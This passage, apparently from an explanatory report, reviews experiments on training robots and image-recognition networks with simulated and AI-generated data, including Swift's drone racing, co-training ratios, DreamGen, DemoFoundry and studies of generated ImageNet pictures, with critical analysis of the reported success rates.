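Adjusting the simulated hand to match the real one is an example of system identification, one of several methods that use real measurements to improve a simulator. Engineers record a robot carrying out a series of commands, replay the commands in simulation, and look for settings that make the mismatch

(1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(simulated) − sₜ(real)‖²

as small as possible, where sₜ is the state at step t and T is the number of steps. This doesn't always identify the right settings. A block that is hard to push may be heavy, or it may have a lot of friction, and a recording of one push may fit both explanations equally well. Sometimes no settings fit because the simulator's equations leave something out. Researchers can then train a second model, called a residual model, to predict the remaining error and add its corrections to the simulator's output. Some also work from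 camera footage or laser scans to rebuild a whole real scene in simulation.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) relied heavily on calibrating their simulator with data from real flights. Their drone, Swift, raced three human champions around a seven-gate course, using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. The researchers first trained its control policy for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation. They then flew the drone three times on the real course, for about 50 seconds in total, while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They fitted residual models to the errors in the simulated flight and in the drone's estimates of its own position, and continued training in the corrected simulator.

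Swift won 15 of 25 races, beat each champion more often than it lost, and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate. The contest wasn't quite even. Swift had a motion sensor, while the remote pilots couldn't feel their drones move, and it reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often.

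The 50 seconds are only part of the real data used to build Swift. Kaufmann and colleagues also estimated the simulator's aerodynamic forces from flights on the same course, and based its models of the battery and motor controller on flight logs. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, three other methods, including domain randomization, couldn't complete a single lap. These methods did better when the researchers gave them the same model of sensor errors, but only Swift's method reliably finished the course.

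In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) combined realistic models of a walking robot and its motors with randomized physics. This wasn't enough on rough ground, so they added two steps. A "teacher" policy first learned to walk in simulation with exact information about the terrain and the robot's contact with it. A "student" policy then learned to reproduce the teacher's behavior from recent readings of joint and motion sensors, which a real robot also has. The simulated terrain became more difficult as the policy improved, but it was always rigid.

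The four-legged robot nevertheless walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water without cameras. It also carried a 10-kilogram load, almost a quarter of its weight, up steps of up to 13.4 centimeters, though the policy had never trained with a load. In an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, the policy controlled two robots over four 60-minute missions without a failure. The training used no recordings of real mud or snow, but simulators for this robot have often included real measurements of its motors. In *Learning Coordinated Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion by Imitating a Centroidal Dynamics Planner* (2021), for example, a neural network trained on real data simulates the motors, as in other work on the same robot.

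### Co-training on simulated and real demonstrations

With co-training, the simulator doesn't have to cover everything. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

L(θ) = w · L_sim(θ) + (1 − w) · L_real(θ).

Each loss is the average of −log π_θ(a|o) over one set of demonstrations, where o is what the robot observed, a is the action in the demonstration, and π_θ(a|o) is the probability the policy gives that action. The weight w, called the co-training ratio, runs from 0 (only real data) to 1 (only simulated data). In practice, w is the probability that the next training example comes from the simulated set.

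On a cup-moving task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the policy did best when 99% of its training samples were simulated. An even split did worse, and raising the simulated share to 99.5% or more cut success from 95% to as low as 60%. The weight given to each demonstration may explain this. If the demonstrations are of similar length, an even split gives each real one 50 times the weight of a simulated one, so the policy may learn the quirks of those 20 recordings. At 99%, each real demonstration has about half the weight of a simulated one. At 99.9%, it has about a twentieth, so the real data has little influence.

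Maddukuri and colleagues tested co-training on real and simulated data in six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid robot, using 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. The simulated data came from rough copies of the six tasks and from an existing collection not designed for them. People controlled the simulated robots to record a small number of demonstrations, which software then cut up and recombined into thousands. Average success was 45.3% with real data alone, 76.8% with the existing collection added, 81.1% with the rough copies added, and 83.2% with both.

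A good part of that gain comes from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average gain from adding both kinds of simulated data falls from 38 percentage points to 27. The policy trained only on real data was also unusually weak at this task, since doubling its demonstrations from 50 to 100 raised its success to 80%. The researchers tested each policy at three points in training and reported the best score, so all the percentages are probably somewhat high.

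Maddukuri and colleagues tested whether simulated data still helps as the amount of real data grows. They trained the humanoid on four pick-and-place tasks using between 40 and 400 real demonstrations, with and without 4,000 simulated ones, and tested each policy 36 times on objects it hadn't seen. Co-training did better than real data alone at every amount. With 200 real demonstrations, success was 30.6% without simulated data and 70.8% with it. But 400 demonstrations is a small dataset, so the results don't show whether simulation would help a developer that has many thousands.

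The simulated data also has to show the right behavior. In a two-handed task, a humanoid trained on 50 real demonstrations succeeded 15% of the time, and training on 100 raised this to 30%. Training on 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations raised it to 50%. When the simulated data showed robots working with one arm, the humanoid also used one arm and almost never succeeded. A badly placed simulated camera lowered success on the cup task from 95% to 70%, while tuning the simulated physics made no difference to that task.

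Some of the kitchens in these simulators had AI-generated textures on their floors, walls and counters. Comparing "hand-built" with "generated" training data may therefore understate what generators contribute, because the hand-built data already includes some of their output.

*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, adds a detailed reconstruction of the place where the robot will work. The researchers scanned the site with cameras and a laser to produce a realistic background. During the simulated demonstrations, they also moved the target object suddenly so that the data showed the robot recovering. They then tested two policies, ACT and π0, on a humanoid that had to lift an object out of a deep bin and put it in a neighboring one. π0 is a large model that had already been trained on other robot data. Each policy had 20 trials, with up to three attempts per trial.

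| Training data for the task | ACT: first attempt | ACT: within three | π0: first attempt | π0: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 20% | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| 35 real demonstrations | 45% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Both | 65% | 80% | 75% | 95% |

With π0, simulation alone did about as well as 35 real demonstrations. But the results for ACT show that π0's earlier training gave it a large head start, so its 75% is not the result of simulated data alone. Adding the simulated data to the real demonstrations raised π0's first-attempt success by only one trial out of 20. Most of its gain came from retries, so the simulated data may well have helped by teaching it to recover. In a separate test, a person moved the object while the robot was reaching for it. π0 succeeded on its first attempt in 25% of trials after co-training on ordinary simulated demonstrations, and in 60% after co-training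 on simulated demonstrations that included sudden movements. Dong and colleagues tested only one task on one robot, so these figures may not carry over to other tasks or robots.

### Which skills transfer, and to what conditions

Walking and flying have transferred better than handling objects, although none of these experiments compares them directly. This is probably because the simulator has to get more right when a robot handles objects. Engineers can measure a drone or a walking robot in advance, and in normal flight a drone touches only air. A walking robot touches the ground, but it can often correct a bad step with the next one. An arm's success depends on how an object responds to being squeezed or pushed, and nobody may have measured that object. Aljalbout and colleagues consider simplified contact models a particular problem for such tasks, and Maddukuri and colleagues write that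 liquids and deformable objects are still hard to simulate accurately.

Success rates can make the difference look larger than it is, because some tasks require many more steps in a row. Picking up a cup may need only one good grasp, while solving the cube from a full scramble took 43 successful turns and flips. If each of those steps had the same independent chance of success, solving the cube two times in ten would require about 96% reliability per step.

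Most of these robots also worked under conditions that their designers had prepared. Swift had a map of the course, and its simulator was tuned to that course. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes how the course looks, and it had no training in recovering from a crash. Its wins are little evidence that it could fly through an unfamiliar building. Maddukuri and colleagues tested a smaller change by placing objects in the middle of the work area when the real demonstrations had covered only the edges. Co-training raised the humanoid's success rate there from 43% to 100%, but the arm's only from 11% to 28%, even though the arm's simulated data included objects in the middle.

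The walking robot is the clearest exception, because Lee and colleagues used the same policy in several places unlike anything in its training. But the policy only had to follow commands for speed and direction without falling. A human operator or other software decided where the robot should go.

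## Experiments with robots trained on the output of generative models

Hand-built simulators still handle cloth and liquids poorly, and each new simulated kitchen needs its own objects, surfaces and lighting. A video model can generate a clip of a robot folding a towel without anyone writing equations for cloth. Several research groups have trained robots on such output and tested them on household and laboratory tasks.

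### Learning from generated video

The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) credits DreamGen, the NVIDIA-led system behind the cup clips described earlier, with making this use of video models explicit. For DreamGen, Jang and colleagues mostly used WAN2.1, an open video model, to produce the clips. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, estimated the robot's movements from the clips. The researchers trained this network on recordings of the real robot, for which they knew the commands, and gave it no written instructions so that it would learn only how the robot moves.

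The first experiments added generated clips to a small number of real recordings, usually 10 per task. The tasks were hammering, wiping, folding and stacking for a GR1 humanoid; three table-top tasks for a Franka arm; and picking up strawberries and playing tic-tac-toe for the low-cost SO-100 arm. The policy was GR00T N1, a large model already trained on other robot data.

| Robot | Few real recordings | Few real recordings plus generated clips | All real recordings |
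|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, four tasks | 37% | 46.4% | 69% |
| Franka arm, three tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, two tasks | 21% | 45.5% | 38% |

The last column shows how the same policy performed when trained on every recording the researchers had made, 100 per task for the two larger robots and 40 or 50 for the small one. On the humanoid, generated clips closed less than a third of the performance gap between training on few recordings and training on all of them. On the small arm, they helped more than the extra real recordings did, but only because of tic-tac-toe, where success rose from 25% to 65%. Results also varied with the policy. Diffusion Policy, a smaller model, improved slightly on the humanoid's tasks overall, but its score for hammering fell from 35% to 15%.

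In a more ambitious experiment, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the video model on 2,884 recordings of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory, then had it generate clips of 14 behaviors that the recordings didn't contain, such as pouring water, opening a laptop and ironing a shirt. The policy trained on 50 clips of each behavior and on no human demonstrations of it. It scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the pick-and-place recordings. The researchers also photographed ten places where the robot had never worked, generated clips from the photographs, and tested the robot there on 13 tasks. The average score rose from 0 to 28.5%.

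These scores measure progress through a task, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Picking up the bottle earned half a point in the pouring task, so a robot that always picked it up but never poured would score 50%. In the candle task, the robot earned full credit for bringing the lighter to the candle. Partial credit also explains most of the 11.2%, because a robot that can pick things up can often do the first half of another task.

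Even so, this is good evidence of capability transfer. Both policies benefited from the same robot recordings, which contain no pouring or ironing. Most of the difference between them must therefore come from what the video model had learned earlier, although the clips also familiarized the robot with the objects and their positions.

The 2,884 real recordings were essential to this result. They were used to train the video model on how the humanoid can move and the inverse dynamics model to infer its movements from video. Jang and colleagues describe learning new behaviors without any real data from the robot as an open research question. For the first set of experiments, they also fine-tuned the video model on the few real recordings of each task. The Franka arm's video model had already trained on 49,895 recordings from DROID, a public collection made with that type of arm. The small arm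 needed the fewest recordings, 23, which the researchers cut into 112 short ones.

Jang and colleagues used a simulator to test how much a very large number of clips would help. They generated 240,000 clips, 10,000 for each of 24 kitchen tasks. Training on the clips alone gave a success rate of 20.6%, compared with 17.4% for 30 human demonstrations per task and 32.1% for 100. Adding the clips to the 100 demonstrations raised success to 39.9%, but adding 200 more human demonstrations instead raised it to 49.6%. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of clips, so each equal gain required multiplying that number by about the same factor. Producing the clips took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 20 minutes of GPU time per clip.

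### Predicting the robot's success from the clips

If scores for a video model's clips could predict how well a robot trained on them performs, developers could estimate what robots can learn from the model without training one each time. Jang and colleagues built DreamGen Bench for this purpose. The benchmark gives a video model a starting picture and an instruction. Other AI models then score the resulting clip on whether the robot in it completes the task and whether the motion looks physically plausible.

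The researchers scored four video models on the benchmark, each before and after fine-tuning on the robot. For each of the eight versions, they trained a policy on 7,000 of its clips and tested that policy in the simulated kitchens. Versions with higher benchmark scores tended to produce more successful policies.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Before fine-tuning, none of the four models followed the instruction in more than about 4% of the simulated-kitchen clips, by one automatic grader's count. After fine-tuning, all four did so in at least 69%. A correlation across two groups this far apart mostly reflects that useless clips make useless training data. It is much weaker evidence on whether a good video model trains a better robot than a fairly good one does. The policies in this test also worked only in simulation.

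The automatic graders are better at ranking video models than at measuring how often they succeed. Across the four fine-tuned models, the graders' scores correlated with people's judgments at more than 0.9. But for one of those models, the two graders rated 69% and 8% of clips successful, while people rated 81% successful. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to compare models, but would have trouble setting a fixed threshold on its scores.

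The choice of what to score also matters. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 world models. It scored their videos on 16 measures, such as sharpness, smoothness and physical plausibility, and averaged these into one number. It also tested the models on practical uses, including generating training data for a robot policy, where it measured how much the policy improved in a simulator. Models that made high-quality videos were not necessarily useful for these tasks. This doesn't contradict the result for DreamGen Bench, which scores whether the robot in the clip finishes its task, but it means video quality alone is a poor guide to how much a robot can learn from a generator's output.

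Many models also still make basic mistakes in videos of robots. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) compared robot videos from 25 models and found significant deficiencies in physical realism. According to the overview in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), some studies of world models measure how closely predicted pixels match real ones, while others measure how often a robot succeeds.

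### Practicing inside a world model

DreamGen's video model produces a whole clip, and another network then estimates the movements. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a world model that takes the movements as input. A robot policy receives the current camera images and proposes up to a second of motion. The world model predicts what three cameras would then see, and the policy uses those predictions to choose its next movements. An attempt can continue like this for more than 20 seconds without the real robot moving. Because the policy issues the commands itself, they don't have to be inferred afterwards.

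The researchers used this to improve π0.5, a large policy in the same family as π0, on instructions that it often got wrong. These instructions specified an object's position or size, specified the direction in which to fold a towel, or named unfamiliar objects such as a stapler. For each task, the researchers ran 400 attempts inside the world model. To get varied behavior, they changed the arm's starting position or had a language model rephrase the instruction, for example from "place glove in box" to a request to put the cloth inside the box. People watched the attempts and kept 25 to 50 successful ones, and the researchers then trained the policy on these.

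On the real robot, average success rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. The gain was largest for picking an object by its position (from 29% to 88%) and smallest for folding a towel in a given direction (from 58% to 80%).

The policy could already grasp and fold, so it mainly learned which object or direction an instruction meant. Guo and colleagues don't expect their world model to be accurate enough to improve physical skill on instructions that the policy already understands. The same policy closed a laptop in 70% of real attempts but 5% of simulated ones, and put an object in a drawer in 80% of real attempts but 30% of simulated ones. The world model simulated collisions and sliding or rotating objects especially poorly.

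Much of the information in this experiment came from people. The world model had trained on about 95,600 real recordings from DROID, including around 19,000 failures, which gave it examples of what happens when a grasp goes wrong. People also chose which attempts to keep, and this kind of outside check can make a student better than its generator. Guo and colleagues didn't compare this with spending the same time steering a real robot through the tasks, so the result doesn't show how much work the world model saves.

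### Programs from a language model, pictures from a video model

*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between several generators. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra receives a picture of the scene, a description of the robot and its cameras, and an instruction such as placing a can in a tray. It rebuilds the relevant objects in a physics simulator and writes a program to carry out the task, correcting the code until the simulated robot succeeds. The program looks up where the objects are, so it can be reused after the simulator moves them. A video model then turns the plain computer graphics of each successful run into realistic footage. The physics and the motor commands come from the simulator.

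The video model first had to learn to turn plain graphics into realistic footage. GPT-6 Astra made the training examples by rebuilding recordings from four public robot datasets in simulation and replaying the original movements. It kept a recording only if the outlines of the real and simulated objects overlapped by at least 80%. In a test of this step, about 40% of recordings passed after three rounds of correction. The final set had 1,884 video pairs. Nobody had to demonstrate the new tasks, but the system still depends on other people's demonstrations of different tasks.

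Wang and colleagues tested three tasks on a two-armed robot that the video model hadn't trained on: putting a can in a tray, stacking blocks and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy had 30 attempts per task, and an attempt counted as a success only if the object stayed in place after the robot let go.

| Demonstrations per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated, plain graphics | 12.2% | 27.8% |
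| 50 simulated, generated footage | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| 50 real | 48.9% | 62.2% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, plain graphics | 47.8% | 63.3% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, generated footage | 72.2% | 82.2% |

The first two rows use the same movements, so the difference between them is due to the footage. Part of that difference depends on the 1,884 pairs, since π0.5 reached only 44.4% when the video model hadn't trained on them. The table doesn't isolate what GPT-6 Astra contributed, because its programs produced the movements in both rows. To measure that, the researchers would have needed simulations that people had programmed.

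With 100 generated demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 77.8% of attempts, compared with 62.2% for 50 real ones. This doesn't show that generated demonstrations are better, because there were twice as many of them and the researchers didn't test 100 real ones. With 50 of each, the results were nearly the same, at 54 successes out of 90 for generated demonstrations and 56 out of 90 for real ones. The 15.6-point difference in the first comparison is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 29 points.

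Comparing unequal numbers can still make sense if the generated demonstrations cost less. Wang and colleagues estimate the average cost of each one, when a task needs N of them, as

C(N) = $9/N + $0.765.

Programming a task with GPT-6 Astra cost $9. Each generated demonstration costs another $0.765 for about 15 minutes on a GPU rented at $3 an hour, enough to produce 30 seconds of footage from three cameras. Over 100 demonstrations, the average cost is about $0.86 each. The researchers estimate that a real demonstration costs $2.42, based on a company blog's figure of $290 per usable hour of recordings.

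On these numbers, 100 generated demonstrations cost about $86 and 50 real ones cost $121. This depends on the blog's figure for an hour of real recordings. If an hour cost less than about $205, the 50 real demonstrations would be cheaper. The formula also leaves out the cost of training the video model, building the 1,884 pairs and recording the original demonstrations. Those costs matter much more to someone who has to train the model than to someone who can download it.

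Generated footage also made the policy less sensitive to changes in the scene's appearance. The researchers changed the color of the object, the background or the lighting, and gave π0.5 30 attempts under each change. After training on footage with varied appearances, it succeeded 21 times with the changed object color, 22 with the changed background and 18 with the changed lighting. After ordinary domain randomization in the simulator, it succeeded 5, 10 and 2 times. Both sets of training data included these kinds of changes, so the test doesn't show how the policy would handle a kind it hadn't been trained on.

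### Keeping the movements real

*RoboDream* (Ye, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from movements that a real arm has already made. The system searches DROID for recordings of similar tasks and renders the arm's motion without surroundings. A video model trained on about 40,000 DROID recordings then fills in the background and objects from pictures of the new setting. The motor commands come from the original recording, so the video model can't introduce a motion that the arm is unable to make.

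One experiment tested Diffusion Policy on four tasks, such as putting a marker in a bowl, with 20 attempts per task and half credit for partial success. The policy scored 36.3% when trained on 50 real demonstrations, 15.0% on 100 generated ones, and 62.5% on both together.

Part of that gain comes from the DROID recordings themselves, not the video model. Ye and colleagues also mixed the 50 demonstrations with the recordings in their original form, and this scored 45.0%. The recordings therefore account for about 9 of the 26 points, and redrawing them in the new setting accounts for the other 17 or so.

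The same video model can save an operator's time. In one experiment, the operator steered the arm through the motions with no objects on the table, and the model added the objects to the footage later. Fifty recordings took 55 minutes instead of about two hours because nobody had to put the objects back after each attempt. The resulting policy scored 32.5%, close to the 36.3% from ordinary demonstrations. People still supplied the movements, so the method reduces the need for human demonstrations but doesn't eliminate it.

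### Rejecting clips that break the laws of physics

A generated video can show a robot completing a task even though its gripper is in the wrong place to do so, as in one example from *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system catches such errors by replaying the inferred movements in a physics simulator and keeping only those that complete the task there.

Grounded-Dreamer uses no human demonstrations of its tasks. It rebuilds the objects in a simulator from a few photographs, and a language-model agent writes code that collects 100 to 150 simulated demonstrations per task. It then fine-tunes a video model and an inverse dynamics model on these demonstrations. An image model makes realistic starting pictures, the video model continues them, and the simulator checks the result. Nobody steers the robot, but people take the photographs and wrote the code templates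 that the agent works from.

The researchers tested seven tasks, including pressing a button, sweeping up trash and slicing a sausage. With 50 verified generated demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded in 55% of attempts on average, compared with about 64% for 50 real ones and 9% for plain simulation. Five real demonstrations alone gave 14%, but adding the 50 generated ones raised this to about 66%. A few real demonstrations may therefore make up for most of what generated data lacks.

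To measure the effect of the replay check, Jiang and colleagues put failed demonstrations back into the training set. π0.5's average success rate fell from 55% to 42% when failures made up a fifth of the set, and to 24% when they made up half. This is strong evidence that bad demonstrations reduce performance. But the researchers chose the proportions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone skipped the check and used whatever the video model produced.

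The replay check is only as reliable as its simulator. It also requires a simulated copy of the scene, and building one is some of the work that video models were supposed to avoid. For a task such as folding a towel, the simulator would have to model cloth.

When Jiang and colleagues changed the tablecloth, background and lighting, the success rate of π0.5 trained on real demonstrations fell to 16.4%, while the policy trained on generated data averaged 49%. They had used the image model to vary these same features in the generated data. They could have edited the real recordings in the same way but did not, so part of the advantage may come from image editing rather than from the generated demonstrations.

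### Where more data stops helping

RoboDream's gains leveled off once Ye and colleagues had added about 200 generated episodes to the 50 real ones. With 400, the average score was 73.75%. They suggest that the recordings they retrieved weren't varied enough, or that remaining differences between generated and real footage limited the benefit. In Grounded-Dreamer, success rose little after about 150 demonstrations, although Jiang and colleagues tested this on only two tasks, both with a drawer.

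DemoFoundry's success rate rose by about 18 points each time the number of demonstrations doubled, from 25 to 50 and from 50 to 100. Doubling again to 200 added 8 points, for a success rate of 85.6%. Some slowing is inevitable as a success rate approaches 100%, but RoboDream's and Grounded-Dreamer's gains slowed well before that. A likely reason is that many clips made from the same few photographs, programs or recordings mostly repeat one another. More varied source material might help where more clips don't, but none of these experiments tests variety and quantity separately on a large scale.

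A large video model doesn't guarantee a capable robot either. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) turned a video model into a world-action model, a robot controller that predicts the next camera images and the robot's movements together. The video model runs in the robot while it works, so the only downstream training data is simulated. The researchers trained it on about 800 demonstrations per task, made with the language-model pipeline AnyTask, and then used it on a real arm without any real demonstrations.

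The model succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts (35%) across four tasks. It lifted a banana and a brick in five of ten attempts each, but opened a drawer and put a strawberry in a bowl in only two of ten each. Diffusion Policy, trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, succeeded in 10 of 40, but it is a different kind of model, and the researchers say this isn't a controlled comparison. They present the work as an early result. Training took about three days on 40 high-end GPUs.

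### How well the results compare

Three of the experiments trained Diffusion Policy separately on generated and real demonstrations. Policies trained on generated data scored 47% against 49% for real data in DemoFoundry, 43% against 54% in Grounded-Dreamer, and 15% against 36% in RoboDream. DemoFoundry and Grounded-Dreamer take their movements from a simulator, or check them in one, for the scene where the robot will work. RoboDream reuses movements from other places, which may explain why its data works so much better as a supplement than alone, though the tasks and robots also differed.

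All these percentages are rough. A robot that succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 19% to 81%, and for 10 of 20 the range is 27% to 73%. On each task, DreamGen tested each policy 10 times, RoboDream and Grounded-Dreamer 20 times, and DemoFoundry 30 times. Averages over several tasks are more reliable. The large gains, such as DreamGen's on new behaviors or Ctrl-World's on unfamiliar instructions, are too big to be due to chance in the trials, but many of the differences on individual tasks could be.

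The choice of baseline affects the results as much as the number of attempts does. Plain simulation did very badly in Grounded-Dreamer, and adding it to real data made almost no difference in DemoFoundry. But Maddukuri and colleagues nearly doubled average success by co-training on ordinary simulated demonstrations. They used thousands of demonstrations and tuned the mixture, while DemoFoundry added 100. A carefully built simulator might therefore match some of what the generators achieved, though with more human work. These experiments are good evidence of capability transfer but weaker evidence of uplift over the best alternative.

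The experiments also differ in how much real robot data they require. Ctrl-World and RoboDream depend on tens of thousands of recordings and DreamGen's humanoid on 2,884, while Grounded-Dreamer's generator needed none from its robot. Grounded-Dreamer's policies did about as well as DreamGen's on average, though the tasks differed. However, π0.5 had already been trained on real robots. Diffusion Policy had no such training and still reached 43%, which is better evidence that generated data can supply most of a simple skill.

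In all six projects, the people who built the system also chose the tasks and ran the tests. That is normal in robotics, where repeating an experiment requires the same robot and weeks of work, but it gives researchers many chances to choose tasks and settings where their method does well. Shang and colleagues provide a partial check, since other people built most of the 14 world models they tested, including Ctrl-World. But they used simulated robots, so the success rates on real hardware still come from the developers' own tests.

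## Experiments with image recognition trained on generated pictures

An image recognition system can learn from labeled pictures alone and is much easier to test than a robot. Researchers can score it on thousands of photographs, whereas most of the robot experiments had 10 to 30 attempts per task.

### Same network, same photographs, different training pictures

Suppose a developer wants a network that recognizes paper cups. In a typical experiment, the developer trains one copy of the network on real photographs, another on generated pictures and a third on a mixture, then tests all three on the same set of real photographs, none of which were used in training.

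Ideally, the networks being compared differ only in their training pictures, but they often differ in other ways. Adding generated pictures enlarges the training set, which also means more training steps if the network goes through the whole set a fixed number of times. Many networks are also first trained on a large collection of photographs, so a system "trained only on generated pictures" may get much of its ability from real ones.

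The test has to use real photographs because a score on generated ones can be badly misleading. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, deliberately constructed a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs but 99.25% of the real ones. Across a varied collection of ordinary networks, low error on generated pictures tended to go with low error on real ones. But a developer with only generated test pictures couldn't have told the constructed classifier from a good one.

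### Whether a generator only repackages its training pictures

*Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of whether text-to-image models could help when few or no real photographs were available. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's image model Imagen on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A standard network trained only on Imagen's pictures classified 65% of real test photographs correctly, or 69% when the pictures had a higher resolution. Adding generated pictures to the real training photographs also raised accuracy, whereas pictures from earlier generators had often lowered it.

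Imagen was trained on a much larger collection before it was trained on ImageNet. The gain might therefore have come from the photographs in that collection rather than from the generator.

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared generated and real pictures as training data for five recognition tasks. For each task, they generated relevant pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and searched for real ones in LAION-2B, the public collection of two billion captioned pictures that Stable Diffusion had learned from. They then fine-tuned the same network separately on each set.

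Of the five tasks, generated pictures helped most with telling aircraft models apart. Training on 139,000 of them raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. About 15,000 retrieved photographs raised accuracy as much as 500,000 generated pictures did. All these scores were measured after a final training step on the benchmark's own photographs. Retrieved photographs also matched or beat generated pictures on the other four tasks. Adding generated pictures to the retrieved aircraft photographs made the network worse.

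Some of the generated airliners had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, details that distinguish one aircraft model from another. Geng and colleagues also passed the retrieved photographs through Stable Diffusion, which preserved most of their content but added the generator's small visual flaws. On aircraft, any amount of this alteration lowered accuracy. Training on the altered photographs still worked better than training on fully generated pictures, so wrong content and small flaws both seem to lower accuracy.

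Some earlier studies that reported success had compared generated pictures of the right subject with real pictures of everything, so part of the apparent benefit came from choosing the subject. The data processing inequality implies that Stable Diffusion's output can't contain more information about aircraft than its training data did. Someone able to search LAION-2B could retrieve real pictures that worked better, so for them the generator offered transfer but no uplift.

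Geng and colleagues point out an important exception for generators whose training pictures are secret. Nobody outside the company can retrieve those pictures, so the generator's output may be the only way to benefit from them. The researchers could run their test only on versions of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern text-to-image model had public training data at the time.

### What newer generators have changed

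Better-looking pictures don't necessarily train better networks. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator was given only the names of 200 ImageNet categories and produced 500 pictures for each one. The researchers trained the same type of network on each generator's pictures, then tested it on real photographs and on further pictures from the same generator.

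| Source of the training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newer generators tended to show one large, centered object against a plain or blurred background. These pictures are easy to classify but cover little of the variety in real photographs. The decline also appeared in object detection, where a network has to find the object as well as name it. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports a similar pattern within one family of generators, where accuracy was 59.2% with version 1.5 and 52.8% with the newer XL version.

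Short prompts explain much of this. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced the category names with detailed captions, the newer generators did much better, although fine textures hardly improved. But the captions described the real training photographs, so this was a best case that someone without those photographs couldn't reproduce. They also didn't test proprietary generators.

Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) got good results with a proprietary generator in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* They took networks that had already learned from ordinary photographs and trained them using only medical pictures generated by Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image model. They measured the chance that a network scores a diseased patient's image higher than a healthy patient's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For pneumonia on one set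 of real chest X-rays, training on generated pictures gave 0.877, and training on the same number of real ones gave 0.908. For kidney stones, the figures were 0.711 and 0.749.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The kidney-stone result is too imprecise to show that the two kinds of training are equally good, since the 95% interval for the network trained on generated pictures runs from 0.60 to 0.82. Peng and colleagues also note that Nano Banana's training data may have included public medical benchmarks. Still, a general-purpose model evidently had enough information about X-rays to generate pictures that trained another network to read them. Cropping the pictures to remove watermarks and odd borders raised the score on a second set of X-rays from 0.643 to 0.792.

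Much of what such a generator passes on presumably comes from the large collection it trained on. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, removed that source by training each generator only on the classifier's training photographs. They tried four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier on six datasets, and accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Generated pictures helped most when they were close to the real ones and the classifier had room to improve. Ordinary augmentation, which adds altered copies of the real photographs, achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps.

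Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, estimated how many generated pictures it takes to replace real ones. Their test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. If a classifier starts with 5,000 photographs, their fitted formula for the number of generated pictures G that does as much as R further photographs is

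G ≈ 4,400 × (2.53^(R/5,000) − 1).

By the paper's first formula, replacing 5,000 photographs takes about 6,700 generated pictures, and replacing 10,000 takes nearly 24,000. The generator was trained only on the 5,000 photographs. For pictures from the general-purpose Stable Diffusion 1.4, the corresponding formula gives about 16,000 and 63,000. These figures are rough. For a starting set of 25,000 photographs, the first formula implies that generated pictures are worth more than real ones, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

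Wang and colleagues also trained a network to tell their generated pictures from real ones, and it was right more than 98% of the time. Such an easily detected difference makes the domain-adaptation bound very loose, but training on the pictures still improved the classifier.

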